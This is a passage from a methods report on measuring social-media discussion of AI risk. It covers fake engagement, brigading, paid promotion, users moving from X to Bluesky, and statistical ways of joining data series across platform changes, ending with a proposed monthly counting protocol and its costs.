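| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement remaining, 2024 | Fake engagement remaining, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | almost 100% | 68% or 83% |
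| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | 100% |

TikTok has two figures for 2025 because the report's text and table give different numbers. Across the seven platforms tested, which also included the Russian network VKontakte, the average share of fake accounts removed rose from 13 percent in 2024 to 50.4 percent in 2025. However, removing an account doesn't always remove its likes. VKontakte removed 96 percent of the fake accounts but left 70 percent of the engagement in place.

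Better enforcement against fake engagement can create a false trend. In the 2022 test, 82 percent of fake engagement on X survived for four weeks. Suppose AI-risk posts received 1,000 genuine likes and 1,000 bought ones in both 2022 and 2025, and a researcher recorded the totals after four weeks. The researcher would find about 1,820 likes in 2022 and 1,430 in 2025, a fall of more than a fifth, even though the number of genuine likes stayed the same.

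In the advertising test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues got far more views, 206,234 for €130, by running advertisements from bought accounts. Many of the viewers were probably real people, because the platforms distributed the advertisements. X's public view counts include paid views, so a campaign group could have a high count without buying fake views.

This evidence doesn't show how many likes on AI-risk posts are fake. The commercial accounts in the study otherwise promoted mostly cryptocurrency scams, advertising and other non-political material, although political promotion was increasing each year. Anyone could afford to buy engagement in the AI debate, but that isn't evidence that a particular person did.

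### Brigading on Reddit

The Riga test did not cover Reddit, where real people can distort a discussion without buying anything. Someone in another community or a private chat might link to a thread about AI and ask people there to vote or comment on it. If a community's members give a post 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes, its score is 30. If 60 outsiders then downvote it, the score falls to −30, even though most members who voted liked it.

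Vote manipulation can change a post's comment count as well as its score, because Reddit uses votes to rank posts. A burst of downvotes can hide a post from people who would have commented on it, and a burst of upvotes can show it to more of them. In the random voting experiment described earlier, even one early vote could change a post's later score. Organised reporting can also lead moderators to remove a post, which lowers the post count.

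Outside researchers can't see who voted on a thread, but they can check how many of its commenters had taken part in the community before. If newcomers usually write 20 percent of the comments but wrote 80 percent in the hours after someone linked to the thread elsewhere, brigading is a plausible explanation. However, a post that reaches Reddit's front page also attracts newcomers, and some people follow a link out of curiosity without anyone asking them to intervene.

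In *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (2018), Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues used links between 36,000 Reddit communities to find conflicts in which a hostile post in one community led its members to comment in another. Fewer than 1 percent of communities started 74 percent of the conflicts. If AI debates follow the same pattern, a few communities could be responsible for most of the brigading, and researchers could check the links from those first.

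Supporters and opponents of AI art on Reddit often accuse each other of brigading. An accusation alone is weak evidence, because a sudden wave of disagreement looks much the same to its target whether or not anyone organised it. Still, brigading could skew results based on comments. The earlier finding that negative comments about AI outnumbered positive ones on r/aiwars, a community for arguing about AI, might reflect the views of regular members or of visitors from elsewhere.

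Brigading is less of a problem for Pessianzadeh and colleagues' monthly series on trust and distrust because they calculated the shares from post counts, without using votes. A brigade would have to publish many posts, or get many removed, to change their results. A series of AI-risk posts on Reddit is likewise safer if it includes posts with low scores, because a brigade then can't exclude posts by downvoting them.

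### Paid influencers and advertising

Groups that want stricter AI policy and groups that oppose it both pay to reach the public. On the safety side, Manifund supports makers of AI safety videos, as described in the comparison of their cost-effectiveness. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, offers grants to online creators through its Digital Media Accelerator. On the industry side, Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign in November 2025 in favour of a single national AI policy. The group is affiliated with Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

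These payments differ in how much the resulting content reflects the creator's own interests. A grant may let someone who already makes videos about extinction risk produce more of them. Payment for a particular message may lead someone to raise a subject they would otherwise have ignored. In both cases the creator and viewers are real, so a bot detector would flag neither.

A few paid posts can greatly increase reach. If a group paid 20 creators to make one video each, and each video got 500,000 views, the campaign would add 10 million views. In the example with 10,000 posts and 40 million views, this would raise total views by 25 percent but the number of posts by only 0.2 percent.

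Researchers can identify some paid videos on YouTube because the platform asks creators to declare paid promotions and its API shows the declaration. However, creators who receive a general grant for their channel may not declare it on any particular video, and some creators may fail to declare a payment. Published grant lists can reveal some of this undeclared funding. AI companies also pay creators to promote their products, which increases the number of posts about AI and can lower the share that concerns risk.

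### Was the September 2026 wave organised?

After Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views in September 2026, some people argued that a campaign was behind it. Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026) described talk of coordinated media campaigns and "Chinese psyops" as conspiracy theories. The word "campaign" can mean fake accounts, bought views, professional publicity or a group of like-minded people helping one another, and each of these needs different evidence.

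Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was a committed believer in AI catastrophe before joining the industry, and chose when to resign with the support of an effective altruist network. Goertzel, a longtime AI developer who opposes slowing AI down, points out that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. He also cites a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that funds effective altruist causes, but calls the exact figure "online gossip".

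If correct, these details show that Coxon had links to the movement before working at OpenAI, but not that anyone in it planned the resignation or spread the post. Goertzel's strongest evidence of a plan is general advice from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Many people may have followed that advice without taking part in a joint publicity campaign. Goertzel himself says Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

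The technology publication Pirate Wires made a more specific claim on 24 September. Its summary, reposted in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), says that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation. One unnamed source also said the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

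If the source is right about Soares, someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand and planned press coverage around it, so part of the media response was organised. But the claim comes from anonymous sources, and it is about arranging interviews, which doesn't create fake views on X. The post had also spread widely by the next morning, probably before most of the interviews appeared.

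Another, simpler explanation for much of the spread on X is that real people with large audiences responded to the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the morning after the post. Other AI researchers echoed the warning. Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of rival companies expressed varying degrees of support. Each of them gave journalists and other users something new to discuss.

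Another explanation from critics is that the companies' statements are commercially motivated. Amodei proposed relaxing competition law so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown, and Gazetteer SF noted that this could also give them more control over prices. A commercial motive would be a reason to doubt what the executives said, but it wouldn't mean that the people who read and shared their posts were fake. It also fits poorly with Coxon's post, which attacked Anthropic.

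None of these accounts of the post's spread includes evidence that bots or bought views caused it. A researcher could look for such evidence by comparing the ages, follower counts and repost times of the accounts that reposted Coxon's announcement in its first hours with those of accounts that reposted other viral posts that day. Researchers can't do the same for likes, because X hides who gave them. X could use its unpublished records to check both reposts and likes, and whether the same accounts had acted together before.

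## The move to Bluesky and other platforms

The number of posts on X can fall because people are posting elsewhere. Since Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, users have joined rival platforms in waves, mainly Mastodon (a network of thousands of independently run servers), Bluesky (which works much like the old Twitter) and Meta's Threads. Most of the users researchers have tracked kept using X as well.

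### Mastodon in 2022

Mastodon reported that more than a million people registered between 27 October and 12 November 2022. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) matched 136,009 Twitter users to Mastodon accounts on 2,879 servers. The study found them by searching for tweets with phrases such as "bye bye twitter", so it probably misses people who moved without tweeting about it.

Many users who moved from Twitter to Mastodon soon stopped posting. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) reports that 69 percent were still active after one month, 55 percent after three months and 45 percent after six. Almost a year after Musk's purchase, more than 95 percent still had an account but only 27.5 percent had been active in the past month, so counting accounts would have overstated the number of active users more than threefold.

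Few of the people who joined Mastodon left Twitter. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) found that 99 percent of about 2,000 people who joined Mastodon continued to tweet afterwards. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) found that about 80 percent of scholars who joined Mastodon early were still active on Twitter and 3 percent had been silent since November 2022. Ten percent had locked their accounts, which also hides their old tweets from archive searches.

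### Academics on Bluesky

Bluesky started in 2023 as an invitation-only service and opened to everyone in February 2024. It had three million users at that point and 25.9 million that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026).

*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on who moved. The researchers compared the profiles of 276,431 academics on X with all 16.7 million Bluesky accounts that existed on 10 December 2024. Software shortlisted similar profiles and then judged whether each pair belonged to the same person. Only 53 percent of the matched academics used the same handle on both sites, so a search by username would have missed nearly half of them.

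By that date, 18 percent of the academics had joined Bluesky, as had 27 percent of those who had used X at all since the start of 2024. By early 2025, 18.6 percent of the joiners had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5 percent of the other academics. If the joiners would otherwise have deleted their accounts at the same rate as the rest, the move to Bluesky led only about 1.3 percent of the whole group to delete their X accounts (18 percent of the 7.1-point difference). The loss of posts could be larger, since someone who goes from posting daily to posting monthly still has an account.

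An academic's chance of joining Bluesky roughly doubled within a day of a contact's move and returned to normal within a week. The largest wave of moves followed the US presidential election of November 2024. A research field's discussion on X could therefore shrink within days, which would look like a sudden loss of interest on a chart.

Only 15.7 percent of academics in engineering and computer science joined Bluesky, compared with 26.8 percent in the social sciences and 31.3 percent in the arts and humanities. But among academics who were similar in field, gender and activity on Twitter, those who had posted about AI were more likely to join. Of the political topics Quelle and colleagues tested, AI was among the three most strongly linked to moving. Critics of AI in the humanities and social sciences may well have moved more often than AI engineers, but the study can't confirm this because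 it didn't separate critics from enthusiasts.

None of these studies tracked AI safety writers as a group. Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread on X in September 2026 and drew replies from other AI researchers, which suggests that many safety writers were still reading the site.

If critics of present harms leave X while people worried about extinction stay, the balance of discussion on X will shift even if no one's opinions change. Suppose X has 600 posts about present harms and 400 about catastrophic risk, and half of the posts about present harms move to Bluesky. The share of AI-risk posts on X that are about catastrophic risk would rise from 40 to 57 percent.

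### User figures in 2026

The latest figures for the three large platforms are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Platform | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Grok | 550 million | March 2026 | Monthly users of either service |
| Threads | 500 million | July 2026 | Monthly users, according to Meta |
| Bluesky | 48.0 million | 2 December 2026 | Registered accounts |
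| Bluesky | 1.1 million | 24 October 2026 | Accounts active that day |

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned X since it bought xAI in February 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a combined total of 550 million monthly users for X and Grok, xAI's chatbot. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features. The other 433 million must have used X, so X alone had between 433 and 550 million monthly users. The combined total had grown by 30 million since December, but the number of people who didn't use Grok had grown by only about 2 million.

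Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July that Threads had 500 million users, Fortune (2026) reported. *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he told investors in October that Threads had overtaken X, but that Meta published no number to support this. The claim is plausible, since 500 million falls within the possible range for X. Platformer's *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?* reports a lower estimate from the research firm Apptopia, which put Threads at 388 million monthly users earlier in the year, with daily users down 61 percent since October 2024. Meta called Apptopia's report "objectively false".

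Bluesky has nearly twice as many accounts as it did at the end of 2024, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*. But by early April 2026 the number of people posting each day had fallen back to its September 2024 level, according to a reader's notes on the article *Is Bluesky dying?*.

Bluesky also has far fewer posts than X. An earlier version of the SpaceX filing reported about 350 million daily posts on X and Grok, including reposts and people's exchanges with the chatbot. On 24 October, Bluesky users published 2.48 million posts and 2.56 million reposts, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026). Together, Bluesky's posts and reposts were about 1.4 percent of the two platforms' combined total, or about 2.8 percent if half of SpaceX's figure is exchanges with Grok.

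### How a move changes the total

The share of all posts that are about AI risk depends on each platform's size as well as on what people write there:

total share = Σ (*w* × *s*)

Here *w* is a platform's share of all posts and *s* is the share of its own posts that are about AI risk. Suppose X has 90 percent of all posts, of which 2 percent are about AI risk, and Bluesky has 10 percent, of which 1 percent are. Posts about AI risk then make up 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 percent of the total. If X's share of all posts falls to 70 percent and Bluesky's rises to 30 percent, that figure falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 percent, although the share of posts about AI risk on each platform has not changed.

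Any change in the total can be split into two parts:

change = Σ (average *w* × change in *s*) + Σ (average *s* × change in *w*)

Each average is over the two dates. The first sum is the change within platforms and the second is the change between them. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.2 = −0.2 percentage points.

The split is most useful when both parts contribute to the change. If AI risk's share had also risen by a fifth on each platform, to 2.4 percent on X and 1.2 percent on Bluesky, the total would have risen by only 7 percent, to 2.04 percent. The formula gives +0.36 points within platforms and −0.22 between them, so the shift towards Bluesky would have offset more than half of the rise within platforms.

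A negative between-platform figure doesn't prove that people discuss AI risk less. For the overall share to fall to 1.7 percent, the people who moved must have started to post about AI risk as often as other Bluesky users do. If they post about it as often as before, the overall share stays the same. This table shows one million posts before the move and three possible results after 200,000 of them shift to Bluesky. All the figures are invented.

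| Case | AI-risk posts on X | AI-risk posts on Bluesky | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 18,000 (2%) | 1,000 (1%) | 1.9% |
| Movers adopt Bluesky's habits | 14,000 (2%) | 3,000 (1%) | 1.7% |
| Typical X users move and post as before | 14,000 (2%) | 5,000 (1.7%) | 1.9% |
| More worried users move and post as before | 10,000 (1.4%) | 9,000 (3%) | 1.9% |

A researcher who counted only X would report a fall of 22 percent in the second and third cases and 44 percent in the last. Using shares instead of counts would remove the false fall if the people who left were typical, but not if they were more worried than those who stayed.

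Bluesky accounts for 1 to 3 percent of posts, so such shifts hardly affect a total for both platforms. They matter much more in a study of a group that moved in large numbers, such as academics. Adding the platforms together also causes double counting, because many people use both. Someone who posts the same warning on X and Bluesky is counted as two authors with one post each, and the duplicate is hard to spot when the handles differ.

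### Bluesky's public stream

Bluesky makes it unusually easy to count posts. Each user's posts, likes and follows sit in a public record on a server, and Bluesky combines the changes to these records into one live stream. Anyone can connect to it for free, without applying for access or facing a monthly limit. X closed its equivalent to most researchers in 2023.

Bluesky's stream provides data that researchers can no longer easily get from X. It includes every public post, so researchers can calculate what share of posts discuss AI risk. It also shows which account liked each post, which X now hides. The stream records deletions, so a researcher who saves posts as they arrive can measure how quickly AI-risk posts disappear. A researcher who starts collecting late can still download any account's older posts, except those the owner has deleted.

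View counts are missing, because looking at a post creates no public record. The stream also leaves out private messages.

Bluesky's data are free, but labelling all 2.48 million daily posts with a language model would cost over $1,000 a day at the price per post that Rowe and colleagues paid to classify Reddit posts. Most projects would therefore still need search terms or a random sample.

Mastodon has no single stream of this kind, so a count there has to combine data from many servers, and some server owners object to data collection. Meta's user totals for Threads can't supply *w* in the formula, because *w* requires the number of posts.

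### AI talk on Bluesky

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI discussion on Bluesky. It covers posts from January 2025 to August 2026 by members of groups found through starter packs, which are lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers. The table shows how many members of each AI-related group posted about DeepSeek in January and February 2025, when the Chinese company's R1 model became worldwide news.

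| Group | Accounts | Posted about DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Artists opposed to AI | 2,398 | 1.2% |
| AI research | 1,826 | 10.7% |
| General AI | 1,322 | 21.1% |
| Activists against AI | 588 | 16.0% |
| Activists for AI | 349 | 19.8% |
| Artists who use AI | 277 | 4.3% |

AI safety writers have no group of their own, and some may be in the research or general groups.

Across these groups and eleven academic ones, posts naming the main AI models mostly came in short bursts after a release or scandal. Mentions of DeepSeek peaked highest and then faded. Claude was the exception, with mentions rising in early 2026 and staying high. Some of the bursts must have included posts about AI risk, since they followed a backlash over military use of Claude and a scandal over child sexual abuse images involving Grok, but a search for product names can't show how many posts were about risk.

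Huynh and colleagues also tried to separate people's direct reactions to news from the effect of seeing others post. In their model, a person who hasn't yet posted about a subject starts at this rate:

rate = β × (followed accounts now posting about it) + μ

The first term represents spread through the network and μ represents outside news. On the day DeepSeek reached the mainstream press, μ rose to about 110 times its usual level among both activists who support AI and those who oppose it. Interest then spread further among the supporters. Their reproduction number peaked at 1.8, compared with 1.1 for the opponents. This number must exceed 1 for a subject to keep spreading through the network without more news. Supporters' activity also peaked a day and a half later than opponents' activity. Two groups can thus react equally to an event and still produce bursts of different size and length.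 The results cover one event that wasn't mainly about risk, and the model restarts from the real data every few days, which makes its close fit less impressive.

Evidence on whether Bluesky is more hostile to AI than X is indirect. Bluesky's users lean strongly to the left, as Quelle and colleagues note, and Huynh and colleagues found nearly nine times as many accounts in starter packs for artists who reject AI as in packs for artists who use it. But starter packs don't represent all users, and the artists who reject AI rarely posted about DeepSeek. Opposition to AI infrastructure does draw attention on Bluesky, where the effects of data centres on communities were the sixth most popular trending topic on 24 October 2026, according to bskycheck.

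To compare X and Bluesky directly, researchers would apply one classifier to posts from the same weeks on both platforms. They should also compare posts by people who use both. If the same person sounds angrier about AI on Bluesky than on X, the audience probably affects what they write. If not, any difference in tone comes from who uses each platform.

### Discord, group chats and newsletters

Some discussion of AI takes place on Discord, which has no public stream of messages. Discord hosts chat communities called servers, many of which people join by invitation. An invitation usually shows how many members a server has and how many are online, but not what they discuss. A researcher can count messages and authors with an administrator's permission, though servers whose administrators agree may differ from those whose administrators refuse.

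Group chats on Signal or WhatsApp are even harder to measure, because outsiders may not know they exist. Members could donate copies of their chats, but these would include messages from people who never agreed to take part. If ten researchers who each wrote 20 public replies a week about AI risk moved their argument to a group chat, the count would fall by 200 posts a week even though the argument continued.

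Newsletters are easier to count. Substack, a newsletter platform, keeps dated archives, so a researcher can track how many issues from a fixed list of newsletters discuss AI risk. The archives often show likes and comments, but subscriber numbers are often rounded or hidden, and normally only the author can see how many people opened an issue. A newsletter issue also contains more than a single post. A writer who replaces a 20-post thread on X with one long issue lowers the combined count of posts and issues by 19, even if the issue covers more and has more readers.

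Surveys can fill part of this gap by asking people how often they discuss AI risk in private chats. Repeating the question every few months could show whether private discussion is growing while public posts decline.

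## Joining a series across a break

When a data source closes or changes, a team can sometimes estimate what the old source would have gone on to show. The safest method needs an overlap, meaning some months that both the old source and the new one cover. In this invented example, the overlap lasts three months:

| Month | Old source | New source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12,000 | 4,000 | 3.00 |
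| February | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3.33 |
| March | 14,000 | 5,000 | 2.80 |
| Total | 36,000 | 12,000 | 3.00 |

If the new source finds 6,000 posts in June, the old one would probably have found about 18,000. The lowest and highest monthly ratios give a range of 16,800 to 20,000. If the old source had found 15,000 posts the previous December, the estimated rise by June would be about 20 percent, but it could be anywhere from 12 to 33 percent. Comparing two months from the same source avoids this extra uncertainty.

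Multiplying assumes that the new source misses the same proportion of posts every month. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017), a guide for national statistics offices, also describes adding the average difference. Here that is 8,000 posts, so June would come to 14,000 instead of 18,000. Converting old counts to the new source would mean subtracting 8,000, which would turn a month with 7,000 posts into −1,000, so a ratio is usually the better choice for counts. Both methods assume a constant gap, which van den Brakel and colleagues consider often unrealistic over long periods.

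The two sources must cover the same months, but researchers can collect the data years apart. The paid service described in X's *Post Counts* reaches back to 2006, so it can supply simple keyword counts on X from before and after 2023 without a join. A team that saved some of these counts before the closure could repeat the same requests now to see whether the totals have changed.

Deleted posts can bias an overlap that a team creates late. Suppose a team has a live collection from early 2023 and, in December 2026, searches X for posts from those same months. By the 2022 decay curve, about 50 percent of those posts would remain, compared with 84 percent of posts from a month ago. Scaling the November 2026 count by the early 2023 ratio would therefore make it about two-thirds too high. Correcting for age would help, but Pfeffer and colleagues warned that their curve couldn't account for events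 such as a mass exodus from Twitter.

Posts on different subjects also disappear at different rates. For *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) tried in October 2021 to re-collect tweets that the Internet Archive had saved from a live 1 percent sample. Elmas recovered 61 percent of a general sample from 2020 and 70 percent of tweets about the iPhone, but only 15 percent of those about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters Twitter had suspended in large numbers. A team should therefore calculate its ratio from AI-risk posts instead of using one from another subject.

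Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024) compared the Content Library with CrowdTangle in March 2024, while both were running. The Content Library searched everything that Meta classed as public, and CrowdTangle covered much less. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) gives 14 August as the closing date, so researchers studying Facebook who had access to both tools had several months to work out the ratio between their counts. That ratio would hold only while the pages that CrowdTangle covered kept the same share of the discussion. If smaller pages later took up AI risk, using the ratio to scale Content Library counts would overestimate what CrowdTangle would have found.

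### Errors in an overlap

Even a long and expensive overlap can give the wrong answer. The US government redesigned its main unemployment survey in January 1994. For 18 months beforehand, it tested the new method on a separate sample of about 12,000 households while the old survey continued with 60,000. Based on this comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the redesign to raise the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point.

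The government then swapped the methods, using the old one on the smaller sample. If the new method raised the rate, the smaller sample should now have had a lower rate than the main survey. But *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller 1998) reports that its rate stayed higher. Something else about that sample, perhaps its interviewers or how they were supervised, may have caused the gap. After allowing for this, Polivka and Miller found no statistically significant effect of the redesign on the total unemployment rate.

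A team counting posts could make a similar mistake by changing its data source and its list of search terms at the same time. The ratio would then combine the effects of both changes. Running the old and new lists on both sources would separate the two effects.

Each further join adds error. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) built a daily series of 1,919 days from Google Trends, which reports the popularity of searches on a scale from 0 to 100. The series was made from 250-day pieces that overlapped by 45 days, which takes about nine joins. If every join made the next piece 2 percent too high relative to the one before, the last piece would be about 20 percent too high.

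*Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (West, 2020) calculates such limits for a related problem, comparing searches of very different popularity through a chain of intermediate ones. Google rounds to whole numbers, so a reported 10 could be anything from 9.5 to 10.5, an error of up to 5 percent, while the error for a reported 50 is at most 1 percent. The ratios between the upper and lower limits multiply along the chain, and West's software chooses the chain with the tightest limits. For posts, one archive that covers the whole period is usually better than several short collections joined in turn.

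### Without an overlap

Without an overlap, a team knows only the changes within each segment of the series. Suppose the old source rose from 10,000 posts in January to 12,000 in March and then closed. The new source rose from 3,000 in April to 3,600 in June. Discussion grew by a fifth within each segment, but the change from March to April is unknown. If the old source finds a fixed proportion *c*₁ of all posts and the new one *c*₂, then

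April count / March count = (*c*₂ / *c*₁) × (April posts / March posts)

The left side is 3,000 / 12,000, or 0.25. If the new source returns a quarter as many posts as the old one for the same period, discussion stayed level. If it returns an eighth as many, discussion doubled, and if it returns half as many, discussion halved.

Official statistics have the same problem. The US National Health Interview Survey changed its design in 1997 without an overlap, and childhood asthma then appeared to become less common. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) mentions another team's obesity study, which analysed the survey's data from before and after the change separately. A Dutch crime survey changed in 2005 with no money for an overlap, and the estimated number of offences jumped while the government was pursuing a strong policy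 to reduce crime.

Statisticians can try to estimate a break from the series itself. A simple model is

count = trend + β × *D* + random variation

where *D* is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, and β is the size of the break. The model assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued smoothly. If a real event happens at exactly the same time, van den Brakel and Roels warn, the model wrongly attributes its effect to the new source.

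Suppose a source finds a steady 10,000 posts a month until it closes, and its replacement finds a steady 7,500. The discussion may be unchanged, with the replacement finding 75 percent as many posts as the old source would have. The replacement may also find half as many after a lasting 50 percent rise in discussion, or a quarter as many after discussion tripled. All three explanations fit the counts equally well, but the model's estimate corresponds to the first.

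The events of 2022 and 2023 came too close together for this method. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Twitter announced the end of free access on 2 February 2023. News of the pause letter spread on 28 March, the same spring that researchers lost access. Reddit cut off Pushshift on 1 May, the extinction statement followed on 30 May, and thousands of Reddit communities closed on 12 June. In a simulation of an Australian employment survey, van den Brakel and colleagues needed about 12 months of data after a change before their estimate of the break stabilised, but in 2023 another event or closure came within weeks.

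When a source changes, a related series that didn't change can help a team judge whether discussion really jumped. *Twitter-based Uncertainty Indices* describes counts of tweets that contain both an economic word and a word such as "uncertain" or "uncertainty". The series stops in mid-April 2023 because Twitter removed academic access, but a newspaper version continues, according to *Traditional or social media which capture employment better*. Newspaper articles about AI risk could provide a similar comparison for posts. This works only if articles and posts keep rising and falling together, which they may not do if, for example, an open letter aimed at the press affects newspapers more than posts.

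### Panels, shares, ranks and indexes

A fixed panel keeps the same accounts every time the data source changes. *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics* (Smith, Gilsbach and colleagues, 2026) started with Twitter users matched to US voter records and measured how often the accounts those users followed posted about the 2020 election and Black Lives Matter.

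A panel loses accounts over time, which can make discussion of AI risk appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose 100 of a panel's 1,000 accounts post about AI risk in a month, and 150 accounts then close, including 30 of those 100. The number posting about AI risk falls to 70, and their share of the panel falls from 10 to 8.2 percent, even if everyone who stayed posts as before. Comparing only the 850 remaining accounts gives 70 in both months, but excludes everyone who left. The panel also excludes newcomers, so it can't measure whether AI risk is attracting new people.

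The choice of accounts can cause a fall too. Many people who wrote about extinction in June 2023 were reacting to that month's news, so a panel of them would almost certainly post less about it afterwards. A team should choose accounts by some other criterion, such as profession. The academics whom Quelle and colleagues matched between X and Bluesky would be a good starting point.

Using shares instead of counts requires the different assumption that a source misses AI-risk posts and other posts at the same rate. *Storywrangler* (2020) calculates daily shares for words and phrases in a random sample of tweets. It warns that the levels of these shares may not be comparable for phrases of different lengths, such as "NYC" and "New York City", though the shapes of their curves are. The same applies to "x-risk" and "human extinction".

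Elmas's results show that the assumption about missing posts can be badly wrong. If a subject made up 1 percent of the general sample and its posts disappeared at the same rate as posts about QAnon, it would make up about 0.25 percent of the remaining posts. At the rate for posts about the iPhone, its share would rise to about 1.15 percent.

Ranking events within a platform requires less information. If a source finds half of all posts about every event, the counts halve but their order stays the same. A team could rank the pause letter, the extinction statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation by posts on X and again by posts on Reddit, without deciding how many Reddit posts equal one post on X. *Storywrangler* instead ranks all the phrases of a given length that people used each day.

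A ranking doesn't show whether the largest event drew slightly more posts than the next or ten times as many. Platform growth also tends to move later events up the ranking, and a source that loses more posts on busy days, as Twitter's free keyword stream did, can change the order. A team still needs an overlap to rank two events on opposite sides of a break.

An index across platforms combines several series into one number. Suppose each platform starts at 100, and a year later X is at 150, Reddit at 90 and YouTube at 120. A simple average gives 120. Weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent, in that order, give 129. If X then closed and nothing else changed, the simple average would fall to 105. The team can avoid that fall by calculating each month's change only from platforms present in both that month and the one before, but it still has to decide how much each platform counts.

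Anyone who builds an index also assumes that its sources measure the same thing. Buliskeria, Baxa and Sestorad (2024) found long-term trends in newspaper-based indexes of economic policy uncertainty for Britain, Germany, France and Europe as a whole, but none for Italy or Spain, despite those countries' debt crises and political instability. The trends also conflicted with measures of uncertainty from financial markets. ESCoE's *AI Uncertainty Index* uses similar methods to combine news articles from the United States, Britain and other European countries. It covers uncertainty about AI's economic effects, so it can't serve as an index of posts about catastrophic risk.

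Shares are the most useful of these methods for a regular series, and a panel can show whether the mix of authors has changed. Ranks suit studies of particular events. An index is the riskiest because a break on one platform can change the total without readers noticing, so anyone who publishes one should also publish the series for each platform.

### A monthly protocol for late 2026

A small team could run separate series for X, Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky using two fixed searches, a broad one for posts about AI and a narrow one for phrases about catastrophic risk. On X, both searches should cover only English posts and exclude reposts. The team would request daily counts for each search, then buy up to 20,000 posts that match the narrow one. If more than 20,000 match, it should buy posts from randomly chosen minutes throughout the month.

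For Reddit, the team would need approval to collect every new post from about 30 fixed communities through the official API. For YouTube, it could follow about 100 fixed channels and search for new videos every week. It should save all posts from Bluesky's public stream that match either search, along with the total number of posts in the stream.

Both lists of search terms should stay the same for a year. The team can then draw up a new list and run the old and new lists together. On X, counting the previous 12 months with the new list takes 12 requests and costs 12 cents, which gives a year of overlap. On the other platforms, the team needs to run both lists for at least three months, unless it has saved enough posts to search again.

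A model can label the matching posts, but two people should also label 400 each month without seeing the model's labels. With 100 posts per platform, half flagged by the model and half not, the team can estimate the model's error rates and correct the counts. Fifty flagged posts are too few for a reliable monthly figure. If precision is 80 percent, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, but it falls to about 3 points with the 600 flagged posts collected over a year. Four times a year, the team should also label posts that the broad search found and the narrow one missed.

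The team should collect every post, along with its views and likes, when it is seven days old. Each snapshot should include the exact search, the collection time and the API used, which Pfeffer and colleagues recommend publishing. Repeating each count of X posts after a year would show whether deletions affect the count service.

To test for bots and very active users, the team could publish three versions of each count. The first would include all posts, the second would count each account at most once a month, and the third would leave out accounts less than 30 days old. If a rise appears only in the first, a few busy accounts probably caused it. If it appears in the first two but not the third, the new accounts could be fake or could belong to people who have just joined the discussion. Checking a random sample of those accounts by hand would help show which.

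A log of platform changes should record what changed, when it took effect, when the team noticed, and which figures it could affect. Open Terms Archive tracks changes to platforms' terms. Its entry on X's pay-per-use terms is dated 28 April 2026, but according to another source, new customers moved to the system in February. The log should keep both dates. Its first entries could include YouTube's August 2026 change to the definition of a view.

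When a change affects the counts, the team should start a new segment and, if possible, run the old method alongside the new one. *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* (Smith et al., 2024) describes the recommended approach for surveys, which is to run a small trial of the new method, expand it if no major problem appears, and keep a small part of the sample on the old method. A team that changes its labelling model could do the same with a few thousand posts a month.

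This table estimates the monthly cost. The X prices are from July 2026, and the cost of model labels is based on the price per post that Rowe and colleagues paid. The amounts of work, hourly wages and server cost are assumptions.

| Item | Monthly amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| X counts | 20 requests | $0.20 |
| X posts | 20,000 | $100 |
| X profiles, to check account ages | 2,000 | $20 |
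| Reddit, YouTube and Bluesky data | Within free limits | $0 |
| Model labels | 60,000 posts | $30 |
| Hand labels | 400 posts, two people, about 7 hours in total | $200 |
| Server and storage | One small server | $50 |
| Maintenance and analysis | 10 hours at $50 | $500 |
| Total | | About $900 |

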